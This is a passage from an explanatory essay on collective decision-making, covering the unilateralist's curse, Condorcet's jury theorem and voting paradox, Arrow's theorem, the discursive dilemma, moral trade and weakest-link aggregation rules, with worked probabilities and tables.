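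His solution has another drawback. It makes every pint matter only because one person's withdrawal stops everyone else from pouring. If the plan links all 10,000 altruists and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of backing out, the water has only a 37 percent chance of arriving. If they had all resolved to pour regardless of what the others did, one or two would probably still have backed out, but nobody in the desert would have noticed the difference.

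## When people share an aim but judge the facts differently

The altruists in the desert all knew that water would help the wounded, but well-meaning people are often less sure what an act will do. If any one of them can carry it out alone, whether it happens depends on the judgment of the most optimistic person.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of scientists working on an HIV vaccine who accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Publishing the discovery could help people develop defences, but could also help someone build a weapon. Most of the scientists think publication is too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

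When each of several people can do something alone, and each relies on their own judgment, the group will do harmful things too often, even if everyone cares only about the common good and nobody's judgment is biased. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

### How the chance of a mistake grows

Suppose *N* people could each carry out an act whose true value to the world is *V*. Nobody knows *V*, so each person estimates it and acts if the estimate is above zero. Each estimate equals *V* plus a random error, and the errors are independent. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is no larger than *x*. If the act is harmful, *V* is negative, and a person wrongly acts only if their error is larger than −*V*.

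1. Each person holds back with probability *F*(−*V*).
2. All of them hold back with probability *F*(−*V*)^*N*, because their errors are independent.
3. At least one person wrongly acts with probability 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

Suppose that *V* is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *F*(1) is about 0.84, so one person makes the mistake with probability 0.16. The probability that at least one person makes it is 1 − 0.84^4, or about 0.50, with four people and 0.97 with twenty. The table adds two more harmful acts.

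| People who could act | *V* = −1 | *V* = −2 | *V* = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 74% |

People are less likely to make the mistake when the harm is large compared with their errors, so better judgment helps. If everyone's errors were half as large, an act with a value of −1 would be as easy to recognise as one with a value of −2 is now, and the risk with twenty people would fall from 97 to 37 percent. But even a small risk adds up over repeated choices. If twenty laboratories face a new choice like the one in the last column every year, the chance that at least one makes the mistake within a century is 93 percent.

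Making the twenty people kinder would not change these figures, because each of them already acts only for the common good. It might help indirectly if kinder people made their estimates more carefully.

The assumption of independent errors matters a great deal. If all twenty people rely on the same flawed study, they tend to be wrong together, and in the extreme case the group is no more likely to make the mistake than one person would be. Most real groups probably fall between that extreme and full independence.

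The same arrangement rarely misses a good opportunity. If an act has a value of +1, one person would miss it 16 percent of the time, but five people would all miss it only about once in 10,000 cases.

Bostrom and colleagues give several historical examples, including Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia in 1859. He reportedly said that they "could do little harm". Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin fits the model imperfectly, because he hoped for some hunting and it is unclear how many others had considered and rejected the idea.

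The physicist Joseph Rotblat is a better example of someone acting for the common good. In 1939, he realised that splitting uranium atoms could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He guessed, correctly, that other scientists were close to the same discovery, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he concluded that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether Rotblat was wrong to share his idea.

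### Vetoes

The curse also applies when any one person can block an act. The most pessimistic person then decides, and good acts fail too often. The mathematics is the same with the sign of *V* reversed. For example, each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. If a resolution has a value of +1 and the five judge it with the same errors as before, at least one will veto it 58 percent of the time.

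National interests explain some real vetoes, but Bostrom and colleagues think others may reflect honest differences of judgment. In 2011, the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that it would impede peace talks. A veto can make people safer if it blocks publication of the recipe for a deadly virus, or less safe if it blocks a treaty to destroy stocks of the virus.

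### Auctions and juries

Economists call a similar problem the winner's curse. Suppose several companies bid for an oil field that would be worth the same to any of them. Even if their estimates are right on average, the company with the highest estimate tends to win and probably pays too much. Unlike the scientists in the vaccine example, who all want what is best for everyone, each bidder is trying to make money for itself.

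Bidders can protect themselves by asking what the field is likely to be worth if they win, and bidding less, but in experiments people often don't. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares theoretical predictions with bids from a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman. In one version, the fully rational bid was about 3.00, but buyers bid 3.78 on average. In another, where winning gave buyers no reason to adjust their estimates, the rational bid was about 2.00 and buyers bid 2.03 on average. So the buyers seem to have been able to choose a sensible price except when they had to work out what winning implied about the value.

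Groups can do much better if they vote. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, concerns a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. If every member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and they judge independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty.

Each person in the earlier model has an 84 percent chance of correctly rejecting an act with a value of −1. If any one of five such people can act alone, the harmful act goes ahead 58 percent of the time. If the same five people, with the same judgments, instead take a majority vote and keep to it, the act goes ahead 3 percent of the time. With 21 people, the chance is 97 percent if anyone can act alone and about 1 in 8,000 under a majority vote.

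But the theorem's assumptions are rarely all true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence one another may still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same methods. Their judgments may be independent given the evidence they share, but sometimes that evidence is misleading and most voters are likely to be wrong. In those cases, adding voters makes a wrong result more likely. If the evidence misleads most people in one case out of ten, the majority in an electorate of millions will still be wrong about one time in ten.

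### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for these situations. Under this principle, people who are acting for the common good and could start or block something alone should become less willing to do so, enough that the group would no longer be expected to act, or refuse to act, too often. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to follow it.

People can share their information and reasoning before anyone decides. If four people pool their estimates and act only when the average is above zero, the chance that an act with a value of −1 goes ahead falls from 50 percent to about 2 percent. But people may not know who else could act, and discussion may not settle their disagreement. Sharing information can itself be dangerous, as it would be if the HIV scientists asked the world's virologists for advice.

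People can also correct their own estimates, as a careful bidder does. Someone who is more optimistic than everyone else is probably too optimistic, so they should act only if their estimate is well above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold when the possible values of *V* follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is 0 for one person, 0.54 for two and 1 for four, if everyone uses the same threshold. Bostrom and colleagues doubt many people could do this in practice. It requires some idea of how many others could act and how reliable their judgments are, and few real decisions have a single number for their value.

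The third remedy is for people to defer to the group in their actions, even if they keep their own beliefs. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even an arbitrary rule would help, such as letting the tallest person decide. More realistically, people can obey existing laws and customs, or hold a majority vote and abide by it. If a vote is impossible, each person can imagine one and act only if they think the majority would approve. People often misjudge one another's views, but imagining a vote should still restrain anyone who realises they are unusually optimistic.

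In the next table, four people judge an act with a value of either −1 or +1.

| Rule | Harmful act goes ahead | Good act does not |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone acts if their estimate is above 0 | 50% | Under 0.1% |
| Anyone acts if their estimate is above 1 | 9% | 6% |
| One chosen person decides | 16% | 16% |
| At least three must vote in favour | 1% | 12% |
| They act if their average estimate is above 0 | 2% | 2% |

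All four remedies in the table miss more good acts than the first rule does. Pooling estimates has the lowest total error, but a vote stops slightly more harmful acts and doesn't require anyone to put a number on their opinion.

American microbiologists tried deferring to the group in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they reached broad agreement on safety guidelines. International cases are harder because, if each country decides under its own laws, the country with the most favourable view of a project will be the most likely to allow it.

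It can also be hard to decide who should vote. Suppose only three laboratories can make a certain virus. Others may have chosen not to develop the ability because they thought the work was too dangerous, so a vote among the three would leave out some of the people most likely to object. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone an act would affect, but that is impossible if voters would first have to learn the secret they are voting on.

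### What if nobody else has acted?

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* applies earlier work on juries to argue that the curse affects only naive people, who act on their own impression without asking what it would mean if nobody else had acted. Bostrom and colleagues largely accept this, since their second remedy relies on the same reasoning.

Suppose five scientists must each decide whether to publish a risky paper, and any one of them can get it published. The paper is equally likely to do good or harm. Each scientist independently forms an impression that is right 75 percent of the time. At first, each assumes that the others will publish if their impressions are favourable.

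A scientist with a favourable impression might reason as follows:

1. If somebody else publishes, my choice makes no difference. So I should consider only the case where nobody else does.
2. In that case, the other four must all have unfavourable impressions.
3. My favourable impression makes it three times as likely that the paper is good as that it is harmful. Each unfavourable impression shifts the odds by the same factor in the other direction.
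4. My impression cancels out one of theirs, which leaves three. The odds are therefore 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1 against the paper, so the chance that it is good is 1 in 28, or about 4 percent.

So the scientist stays silent, despite having a favourable impression and without hearing from the others. In general, if *n* people each have a probability *p* of being right, the chance that the paper is good is 1/(1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(*n* − 2)).

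But the other scientists can reason in the same way. If they would all stay silent whatever they thought, their silence is no evidence about the paper. The first scientist then has only their own impression, which favours publishing. If everyone reasons this far, each scientist is again relying on their own impression.

The essay shows that the scientists can escape this circle if each stays silent after an unfavourable impression and publishes only some of the time after a favourable one. The probability of publishing must be set so that the evidence from the other four's silence cancels out one favourable impression. The paper is then equally likely to be good or harmful, so a scientist with a favourable impression has no reason to prefer either choice. This probability is about 43 percent for five scientists and about 15 percent for fifteen. It is a Nash equilibrium for all of them to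 follow this strategy.

Bostrom and colleagues likewise noted in a footnote to an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013) that the best strategy may involve randomising. Randomising would be odd advice to give a scientist, though, and it does not remove the errors. The table shows how five scientists would do under different rules.

| Rule | Harmful paper published | Good paper withheld |
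|---|---|---|
| Each publishes if their impression is favourable | 76% | 0.1% |
| Each publishes 43% of the time if their impression is favourable | 43% | 14% |
| One chosen scientist decides | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 10% | 10% |

Since good and harmful papers are equally common, the randomising scientists are wrong 29 percent of the time overall, which is slightly worse than leaving the decision to one of them. Adding more scientists would not solve the problem, because as the group grows, the probability of publishing a harmful paper approaches 42 percent and the probability of withholding a good one approaches 19 percent. Under majority voting, both would approach zero, so even perfectly rational altruists have good reason to decide together.

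The essay takes its main theoretical ideas from *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998), which studies juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent may reason that their vote matters only if everyone else votes guilty, and that if so many others believe in guilt, they have probably missed something. The juror then votes guilty too. The paper shows that requiring unanimity can lead to a high chance of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) replies that this model leaves out mistrials and discussion among jurors, which can give jurors a reason to vote for what they believe.

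In practice, many people don't take into account that their vote matters only when it is decisive. In *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (2014), Esponda and Vespa had people vote on whether a hidden colour was red or blue. According to *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022), each participant voted alongside two computers, so the participant's vote mattered only if the computers disagreed. The computers followed rules that made disagreement a sign that the answer was blue, so participants should have voted blue even when red was initially more likely. Between 50 and 80 percent failed to vote optimally, depending on the feedback they received.

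Most participants did vote correctly when they saw the computers' votes first. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) describes a similar pattern among traders, who learned from a price they could see but not from one they had to imagine. This suggests that simply telling people what others have decided could weaken the curse. A scientist who would never think to ask what others' silence meant may still hesitate if told that four colleagues had made the same discovery and kept it secret.

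*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* gives a more hopeful account of how people behave without such help. It cites a study of federal auctions in which firms bid with impressive rationality. But firms that bid regularly can learn from past losses, while few scientists ever have to decide whether to publish the recipe for a deadly virus, so they have little chance to learn from experience.

### Acting alone for the better

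Many people have done a great deal of good by ignoring the majority. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay critical of the principle of conformity, gives examples such as Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, from loyalty to friends to the threat of prison, and that a general principle of conformity would slow progress further.

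Bostrom and colleagues had already raised this objection. In their 2013 version, they admit that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, which they call "embarrassing". Both versions discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American involvement in Vietnam. Most others with access presumably thought that leaking the papers would be wrong, so a vote among those with access would have kept them secret. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a vote including the wider public might have gone the other way.

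They also give reasons why the historical record may not count against the principle. People may remember the successes of lone mavericks better than their failures, or the mavericks may have been lucky. Many of them were in effect making the same bet, that science and innovation would turn out well, so a long run of successes is weaker evidence than it looks.

Another possibility is that people in the past were far too deferential, and the curse happened to offset some of this. If people are still too deferential, removing the curse alone could make things worse. Bostrom and colleagues worry less about this in modern science, which rewards originality. But the critical essay is probably right that pressure to conform remains strong in many other places.

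Some of the essay's examples are not really cases of the curse. Tubman and the slaveholders did not share an aim. One reader of the essay made a similar point about Galileo and Ellsberg. Semmelweis fits better, because other doctors also wanted their patients to live. But a hospital could try handwashing and stop if it didn't work, whereas nobody can recall a virus once it has spread. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer and another of the essay's heroes, judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. He did good by declining to set something in motion, which is usually what following the principle requires.

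Acting alone may be unsafe even if it has done more good than harm on average. A society could gain a great deal from a thousand mavericks and still suffer a catastrophe because of the next one. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues for being selective about where to worry. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing exists to catch dangerous drugs. Entrepreneurs should try ideas that most people think are worthless, since failures do little harm and successes can benefit everyone.

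Armstrong thinks the curse is most worrying when a disaster would be rare but extreme, when regulation is weak, or when a technology is new, and he puts future AI in all three categories. One of his examples is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. When critics challenged this work, the researchers tended to rely on internal reviews and reviews by colleagues with similar priorities. Those checks may be adequate for ordinary experiments, but they were not designed for a small chance of a pandemic, and colleagues who share the researchers' assumptions are likely to make the same errors.

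## When people disagree about what is good

The scientists who disagreed about publishing all wanted the same thing, so more evidence could in principle have led them to agree. Evidence may not resolve disagreements between people who want different things. Two donors can agree on every fact about two charities and still disagree about which does more good, because one cares more about wild animals and the other about people.

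Suppose each of these donors can make one gift. A gift to the donor's own cause adds 3 units to that cause, while a gift to a joint project adds 2 units to each cause. Neither donor wants anything for themselves. The table shows how much each cause receives, with your cause first.

| | Other gives to the joint project | Other gives to their own cause |
|---|---|---|
| You give to the joint project | 4, 4 | 2, 5 |
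| You give to your own cause | 5, 2 | 3, 3 |

Whatever the other donor does, each donor's cause gets 1 unit more if that donor gives to it directly. So both donors fund their own causes, and each cause gets 3 units when it could have had 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though neither donor is selfish. Regan's proof doesn't rule it out because these donors, like Parfit's two parents, don't share all their aims.

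The essay *effective altruism and free riding* gives an example with the same proportions. A utilitarian prefers to fund AI safety research and an environmentalist prefers conservation. Both care about climate change, but each thinks their own cause is 50 percent more important and doesn't value the other's. So climate change gets nothing, although both would be happier if it got all the money. The essay argues that people trying to do good are in this position almost all the time, since they rarely agree completely about values. The benefit of cooperating grows with the number of donors. If a third donor has a third cause, and each joint gift adds 2 units to all three, every cause gets 6 units when they all cooperate and still only 3 when they don't.

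Some readers objected that the example depends on convenient numbers. If a gift to your own cause were worth 20 units to it, you would prefer that to the 4 that cooperation offers, and there would be no dilemma. The dilemma arises only if a gift to your own cause does more for it than one joint gift, but less than everyone's joint gifts together. The essay's author replied that donors whose priorities are that far apart have more reason to campaign against each other. The environmentalist is worse off if the utilitarian pays for advertisements that persuade conservation donors to switch. At the extreme, gifts to campaigns for and against abortion may cancel each other out.

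### Majorities that go in circles

Groups often settle disagreements about what is good by voting. Suppose three councillors must decide how to protect a town from flooding. They agree about the costs and risks of each plan, but they weigh homes, wildlife and money differently.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | Move the riverside houses | Restore the wetland | Repair the barrier |
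| Councillor 2 | Restore the wetland | Repair the barrier | Move the riverside houses |
| Councillor 3 | Repair the barrier | Move the riverside houses | Restore the wetland |

Moving the houses beats restoring the wetland by two votes to one, restoring the wetland beats repairing the barrier, and repairing the barrier beats moving the houses. Whatever the council chooses, a majority would prefer one of the other options. Condorcet described this paradox in the same year as his jury theorem.

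If the councillors vote on two options at a time, the order of the votes decides the result. They can even end up with something that none of them wants. Suppose there is a fourth option, to repair the barrier next year, which every councillor ranks just below repairing it now. The votes might go like this:

1. Restoring the wetland beats repairing the barrier now, with Councillors 1 and 2 in favour.
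2. Moving the houses beats restoring the wetland, with Councillors 1 and 3 in favour.
3. Repairing the barrier next year beats moving the houses, with Councillors 2 and 3 in favour.

The council therefore puts off the repair for a year, though all three councillors would rather do it now. They wanted to protect the town, knew the facts and voted honestly every time, but the town will be unprotected if the river floods this winter. One more vote, between repairing now and repairing next year, would correct the mistake, but somebody has to think of holding it.

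Cycles seem to be uncommon, at least in elections. If three voters rank three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce a cycle, or about 6 percent. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) finds an option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote, called a Condorcet winner, in 86 percent of its cases. In another 8 percent, some option ties with a rival but never loses. The collection even treats bicycle and Formula 1 races as elections. Condorcet winners were least common in rankings of cities, where only 37 percent of cases had one. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) reports that in American political elections where voters rank the candidates, the Condorcet winner almost always won, so nearly all of those elections must have had one.

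### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet's paradox is a problem for majority voting. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other method of combining people's rankings into a group ranking would do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that such a method might have to meet:

- Unrestricted domain: it works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
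- Social ordering: it always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts that option higher.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose preferences the group ranking always follows.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

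Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no method meets all five conditions. Majority voting meets every condition except social ordering.

*From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2024) gives a short proof that builds on Condorcet's cycle. A set of people "wins" if the group ranking matches their preference whenever they all prefer one option to another and everyone else prefers the reverse. Suppose a method meets all the conditions except perhaps non-dictatorship.

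1. It follows from the conditions that the same sets of people win whichever two options are in question, and that if a set of people doesn't win, the people outside it do.
2. Everyone together wins. So there must be some winning set that contains no smaller winning set. Suppose it has at least two members, and split it into two parts. Neither part wins by itself.
3. Let everyone in one part rank the options as Councillor 1 does, everyone in the other part as Councillor 2 does, and everybody else as Councillor 3 does.
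4. The whole winning set prefers the wetland to the barrier, so the group ranking does too. Only the Councillor 2 part prefers the wetland to moving the houses, and it doesn't win, so the group ranking puts moving the houses above the wetland. Only the Councillor 1 part prefers moving the houses to the barrier, so the group ranking puts the barrier above moving the houses. That is a cycle, which the method was supposed to rule out.
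5. The smallest winning set must therefore be a single person. If any set of people without that person could also win, a similar arrangement would produce another cycle. So this person always wins, and is a dictator.

This proof assumes that nobody is indifferent between two options. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) reports that Livson and Prokopenko have since extended the approach to cover ties.

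Arrow proved that every method will break one of the conditions for some combination of rankings. He didn't prove that this will happen often, or that anyone will suffer when it does. The political scientist William Riker read too much into the theorem when he took it to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. If everyone ranks a catastrophe last, any method that meets the weak Pareto condition will rank it last too. The council went wrong because it voted on a series of pairs and stopped too early, and a different procedure could have prevented that.

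But the theorem makes it less clear what Premise 2 means. Saying that "the group does well" assumes a standard for the whole group, which people with different values may not have. They may have to rely on whatever they all agree about, which will often include not drowning. So safety is probably easier to define for such a group than success.

### Ways around the theorem

Cycles cannot arise if people's disagreements are simple enough. Suppose the councillors have decided to rebuild the barrier and only have to choose a height of 2, 3 or 4 metres. Each has a favourite height and likes the others less the further they are from it. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have preferences like these, which he called single-peaked, majority voting always produces a ranking, with the median voter's favourite first. If the three councillors want 2, 3 and 4 metres,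 the council will choose 3.

Their original preferences were not single-peaked, because each of the three flood plans was somebody's last choice, and when preferences over three options are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle option last. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no ordering of Condorcet's three options makes all three voters' preferences single-peaked.

Discussion might help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist David Miller suggested that deliberation can make preferences single-peaked, and List and colleagues have found evidence that it sometimes moves them in that direction. This only requires people to agree on what the choice is about, such as how much to spend, even if they disagree about what is best. But a stable majority can still be wrong. If the median councillor wants a 3-metre barrier, the council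 will choose that height even if the river rises to 3.5 metres.

Another way out is to ask people for more than a ranking. Suppose the councillors score each plan from 0 to 10.

| | Move the houses | Restore the wetland | Repair the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Councillor 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Councillor 3 | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 24 | 15 |
| Middle score | 6 | 9 | 5 |

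The scores fit the same rankings as before, but the wetland now wins clearly. Arrow left such information out on purpose, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. The economist Amartya Sen showed that measuring how strongly each person feels helps escape the theorem only if the strength of different people's feelings can be compared.

Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki found that methods based on the middle score avoid Arrow's theorem without adding up scores. These methods require everyone to mean roughly the same thing by a given grade. If people's standards differ too much, a result much like Arrow's applies again. Late in life, Arrow acknowledged that grading offered possibilities his theorem had not covered.

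Altruists who count everyone's welfare equally already accept that welfare can be compared, so Arrow's objection should not trouble them. But a councillor who values the wetland for its own sake may not accept that the council should choose the option with the most total human welfare.

Methods that use more information can also give people a reason to lie. Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, proposed giving each option points according to its place on each voter's list. Suppose three voters rank four candidates, with 4 points for first place and 1 for last. Two voters put B first and A second, and the third puts A first and B second. B wins by 11 points to 10. If the third voter dishonestly moves B to last place, A wins by 10 points to 9. When critics raised this problem, Borda reportedly replied that his scheme was for honest people.

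Caring about others is no substitute for honesty here. A voter convinced that A would save more lives may feel more justified in lying than one who just hopes A will give them a job.

### Three engineers and a launch

Majority voting can also go wrong when a group has to answer several connected questions, even if its members share the same values. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied this problem, which Pettit named the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had noticed it earlier in courts with several judges.

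Suppose three engineers must decide whether to launch a rocket. They agree that a launch is safe only if a certain seal is sound and the weather is acceptable.

| | Is the seal sound? | Is the weather acceptable? | Should we launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Engineer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each engineer's are consistent. If the team votes on the seal and the weather separately and then draws the logical conclusion, it will launch against the advice of two of its three members. If it votes directly on the launch, it will not launch, even though a majority rejects each possible reason not to. In 2002, List and Pettit proved a general result similar to Arrow's. No method that treats all people alike and all questions alike can guarantee that consistent individual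 judgments will produce consistent group judgments.

The usual reply is that a group can choose which questions to vote on. That choice affects safety. Suppose each engineer has an 80 percent chance of being right on each question, the seal and the weather, with all errors independent. The table compares three rules. In the middle column, the seal is unsound and the weather is fine.

| Rule | Launches with an unsound seal | Cancels a safe launch |
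|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each question | 9% | 20% |
| Majority vote on the launch | 7% | 30% |
| Launch only if all three agree | 0.4% | 74% |

A direct vote on the launch is a little safer than separate votes. Requiring unanimity is much safer but cancels most good launches. If a failed launch would kill the crew and cancelling would delay it by a day, the engineers might reasonably prefer unanimity.

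They could do better still by discussing how sure they are. If a sound seal and an unsound one seemed equally likely beforehand, a vote of two to one leaves a 20 percent chance that the seal is unsound, and the same goes for the weather. The chance that both are fine is therefore 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, and no responsible team would launch with a 36 percent chance that something is wrong. The separate votes make the launch look safe because each one records an 80 percent probability as a yes.

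### Good intentions and other people's business

In 1970, Sen found a conflict between unanimous agreement and individual freedom. In his example, two people, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that many people then thought obscene. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let it corrupt Lewd. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, since it might do him good, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

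If people are free to decide what they read, Prude's wishes should settle whether he reads the book or nobody does. He prefers that nobody does, so nobody reading it is better than Prude reading it. Similarly, Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, which creates another cycle. Each of the three outcomes either overrides somebody's freedom or is worse, in both men's opinion, than another outcome.

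If each man decides for himself whether to read the book, Lewd reads it and Prude doesn't, though both would have preferred the reverse. They would have been content with this outcome if neither cared what the other read, but each wants to improve the other's morals.

A common reply to Sen is that Prude and Lewd could solve the problem by agreeing that Prude will read the book and Lewd won't. But the deal would be hard to enforce, because each man would still be tempted to do as he liked in private, and checking on him would be quite intrusive.

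### Trading across moral differences

Ord (2015) studies such deals more generally in *Moral Trade*. He defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about animal suffering, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the trade makes the world much better.

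Even opponents can trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. They realise their gifts would roughly cancel out, so they both give the money to Oxfam instead.

The two donors at the start of this section could likewise agree to fund the joint project. But each could still get 5 units for their own cause by secretly breaking the deal, compared with 4 for keeping it, so they would still be in a prisoner's dilemma. If they can check on each other, and each round has a more than even chance of being followed by another, repetition turns the dilemma into an assurance game. They could also each leave a deposit that they would lose by cheating.

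Without such safeguards, the outcome depends largely on their moral views. Ord points out that under most forms of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, a person should break a deal when nobody could find out or punish them. Someone who thinks it wrong to break a promise is a safer partner. Two donors who care only about doing the most good may therefore get only 3 units each, while two donors who strictly keep their promises can get 4.

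Traders also need to know what would have happened without the deal. If Paul was about to give up meat anyway, Victoria gets nothing for her money, and even Paul may not be sure what he would have done. Ord thinks this is a serious obstacle that contracts can't remove. It is smallest when the deal is short and the traders know each other well.

Some moral trade already happens. Before the 2000 American presidential election, websites matched supporters of Ralph Nader in closely contested states with supporters of Al Gore in safe ones so that they could swap votes. Gore got a vote where it might matter, and Nader still got one towards the 5 percent he needed for federal funding. Another site planned to cancel out opposing political donations in 2012 and send the money to charity, but it closed before making any trades, probably because of legal doubts.

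A moral trade only has to look good to the people who make it, so it can harm others. For example, two parties in a parliament might support each other's favourite projects, a dam and a chemical works, and leave people downstream worse off. Ord accepts this, but he thinks the overall effect of moral trade is very unlikely to be bad if people of all moral views take part.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay about the long-term future, is also optimistic about the possible gains. It suggests that people with different values could often share "hybrid goods", which satisfy both sides with the same resources, like the donors' joint project. People with similar values may have less to gain. Two believers who each care most about worshipping a different god may find no activity that suits them both, while either might easily strike a bargain with an environmentalist.

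The main worry in the essay is that people who can bargain can also make threats. Suppose Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob pays for something she values, perhaps even a cause she sincerely believes justifies the threat. Whether he pays or refuses, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. She could not have made this threat against him if he had not cared about animals.

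## When a few people can decide the outcome

The councillors, engineers and donors in these examples all meant well by their own standards. Premise 3 is about the few who don't, and whether it holds depends largely on how individual acts combine, which is called the aggregation rule.

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions can combine in many other ways. Sometimes a group gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides, and sometimes it gets as much as its largest contributor provides. Five of these aggregation rules matter here:

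- Sum: all contributions add up, as when neighbours fill sandbags for a shared wall.
- Threshold: contributions achieve nothing until they reach a certain total, as when a village raises money for a bridge.
- Majority: the group does what more than half of its members choose.
- Best single act: one success is enough, as when several laboratories look for the same vaccine.
- Worst single act: one failure is enough to ruin the result, as when each farmer along a river maintains one stretch of the bank.

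In a later correction to his article, Hirshleifer gave a formula that covers several of these rules. Rank the contributions from smallest to largest, and give each a weight:

result = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

If every weight is 1, the result is the sum of the contributions. If the first weight is 1 and the rest are 0, only the smallest contribution counts (the worst-act rule). Putting all the weight on the last weight makes only the largest count (the best-act rule), and putting it on the middle one gives a kind of majority rule. With contributions of 1, 3, 3, 4 and 4, the result is 15 under the sum rule, 1 under the worst-act rule, 4 under the best-act rule and 3 if the middle contribution decides. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, call intermediate cases "weaker link" and "better shot". In a weaker-link case, a low stretch of riverbank may let in some water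 while the higher stretches keep out the rest.

The worst-act rule gives selfish people the best reason to cooperate. A farmer who builds a lower bank than the neighbours floods their own land as well as everyone else's. Under the best-act rule, a selfish laboratory can save its money and wait for another to find the vaccine. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, therefore expected the least free riding under the worst-act rule and the most under the best-act rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. But the worst-act rule also gives malicious people the most power. A farmer who wants the valley to flood only has to dig through one stretch of bank.

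### The same people under different rules

Suppose 99.9 percent of people are good and any one of 1,000 people could cause a disaster. If each person's character is independent of the others', the chance that none of the 1,000 is bad is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. Now suppose only 60 percent of people are good, but 101 of them decide by majority vote. The chance of a good majority is about 98 percent. The table shows how likely each group is to avoid the disaster under different rules.

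| To avoid the disaster | 101 people, each 60% likely to be good | 1,000 people, each 99.9% likely to be good |
|---|---|---|
| One good person is enough | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| A majority must be good | 98% | Almost 100% |
| Two-thirds must be good | 8% | Almost 100% |
| Everyone must be good | Almost 0% | 37% |

Larger groups make the vote safer but the worst-act rule more dangerous. If 10,000 people could each cause the disaster instead of 1,000, the chance that none of them is bad would fall from 37 percent to about 1 in 20,000.

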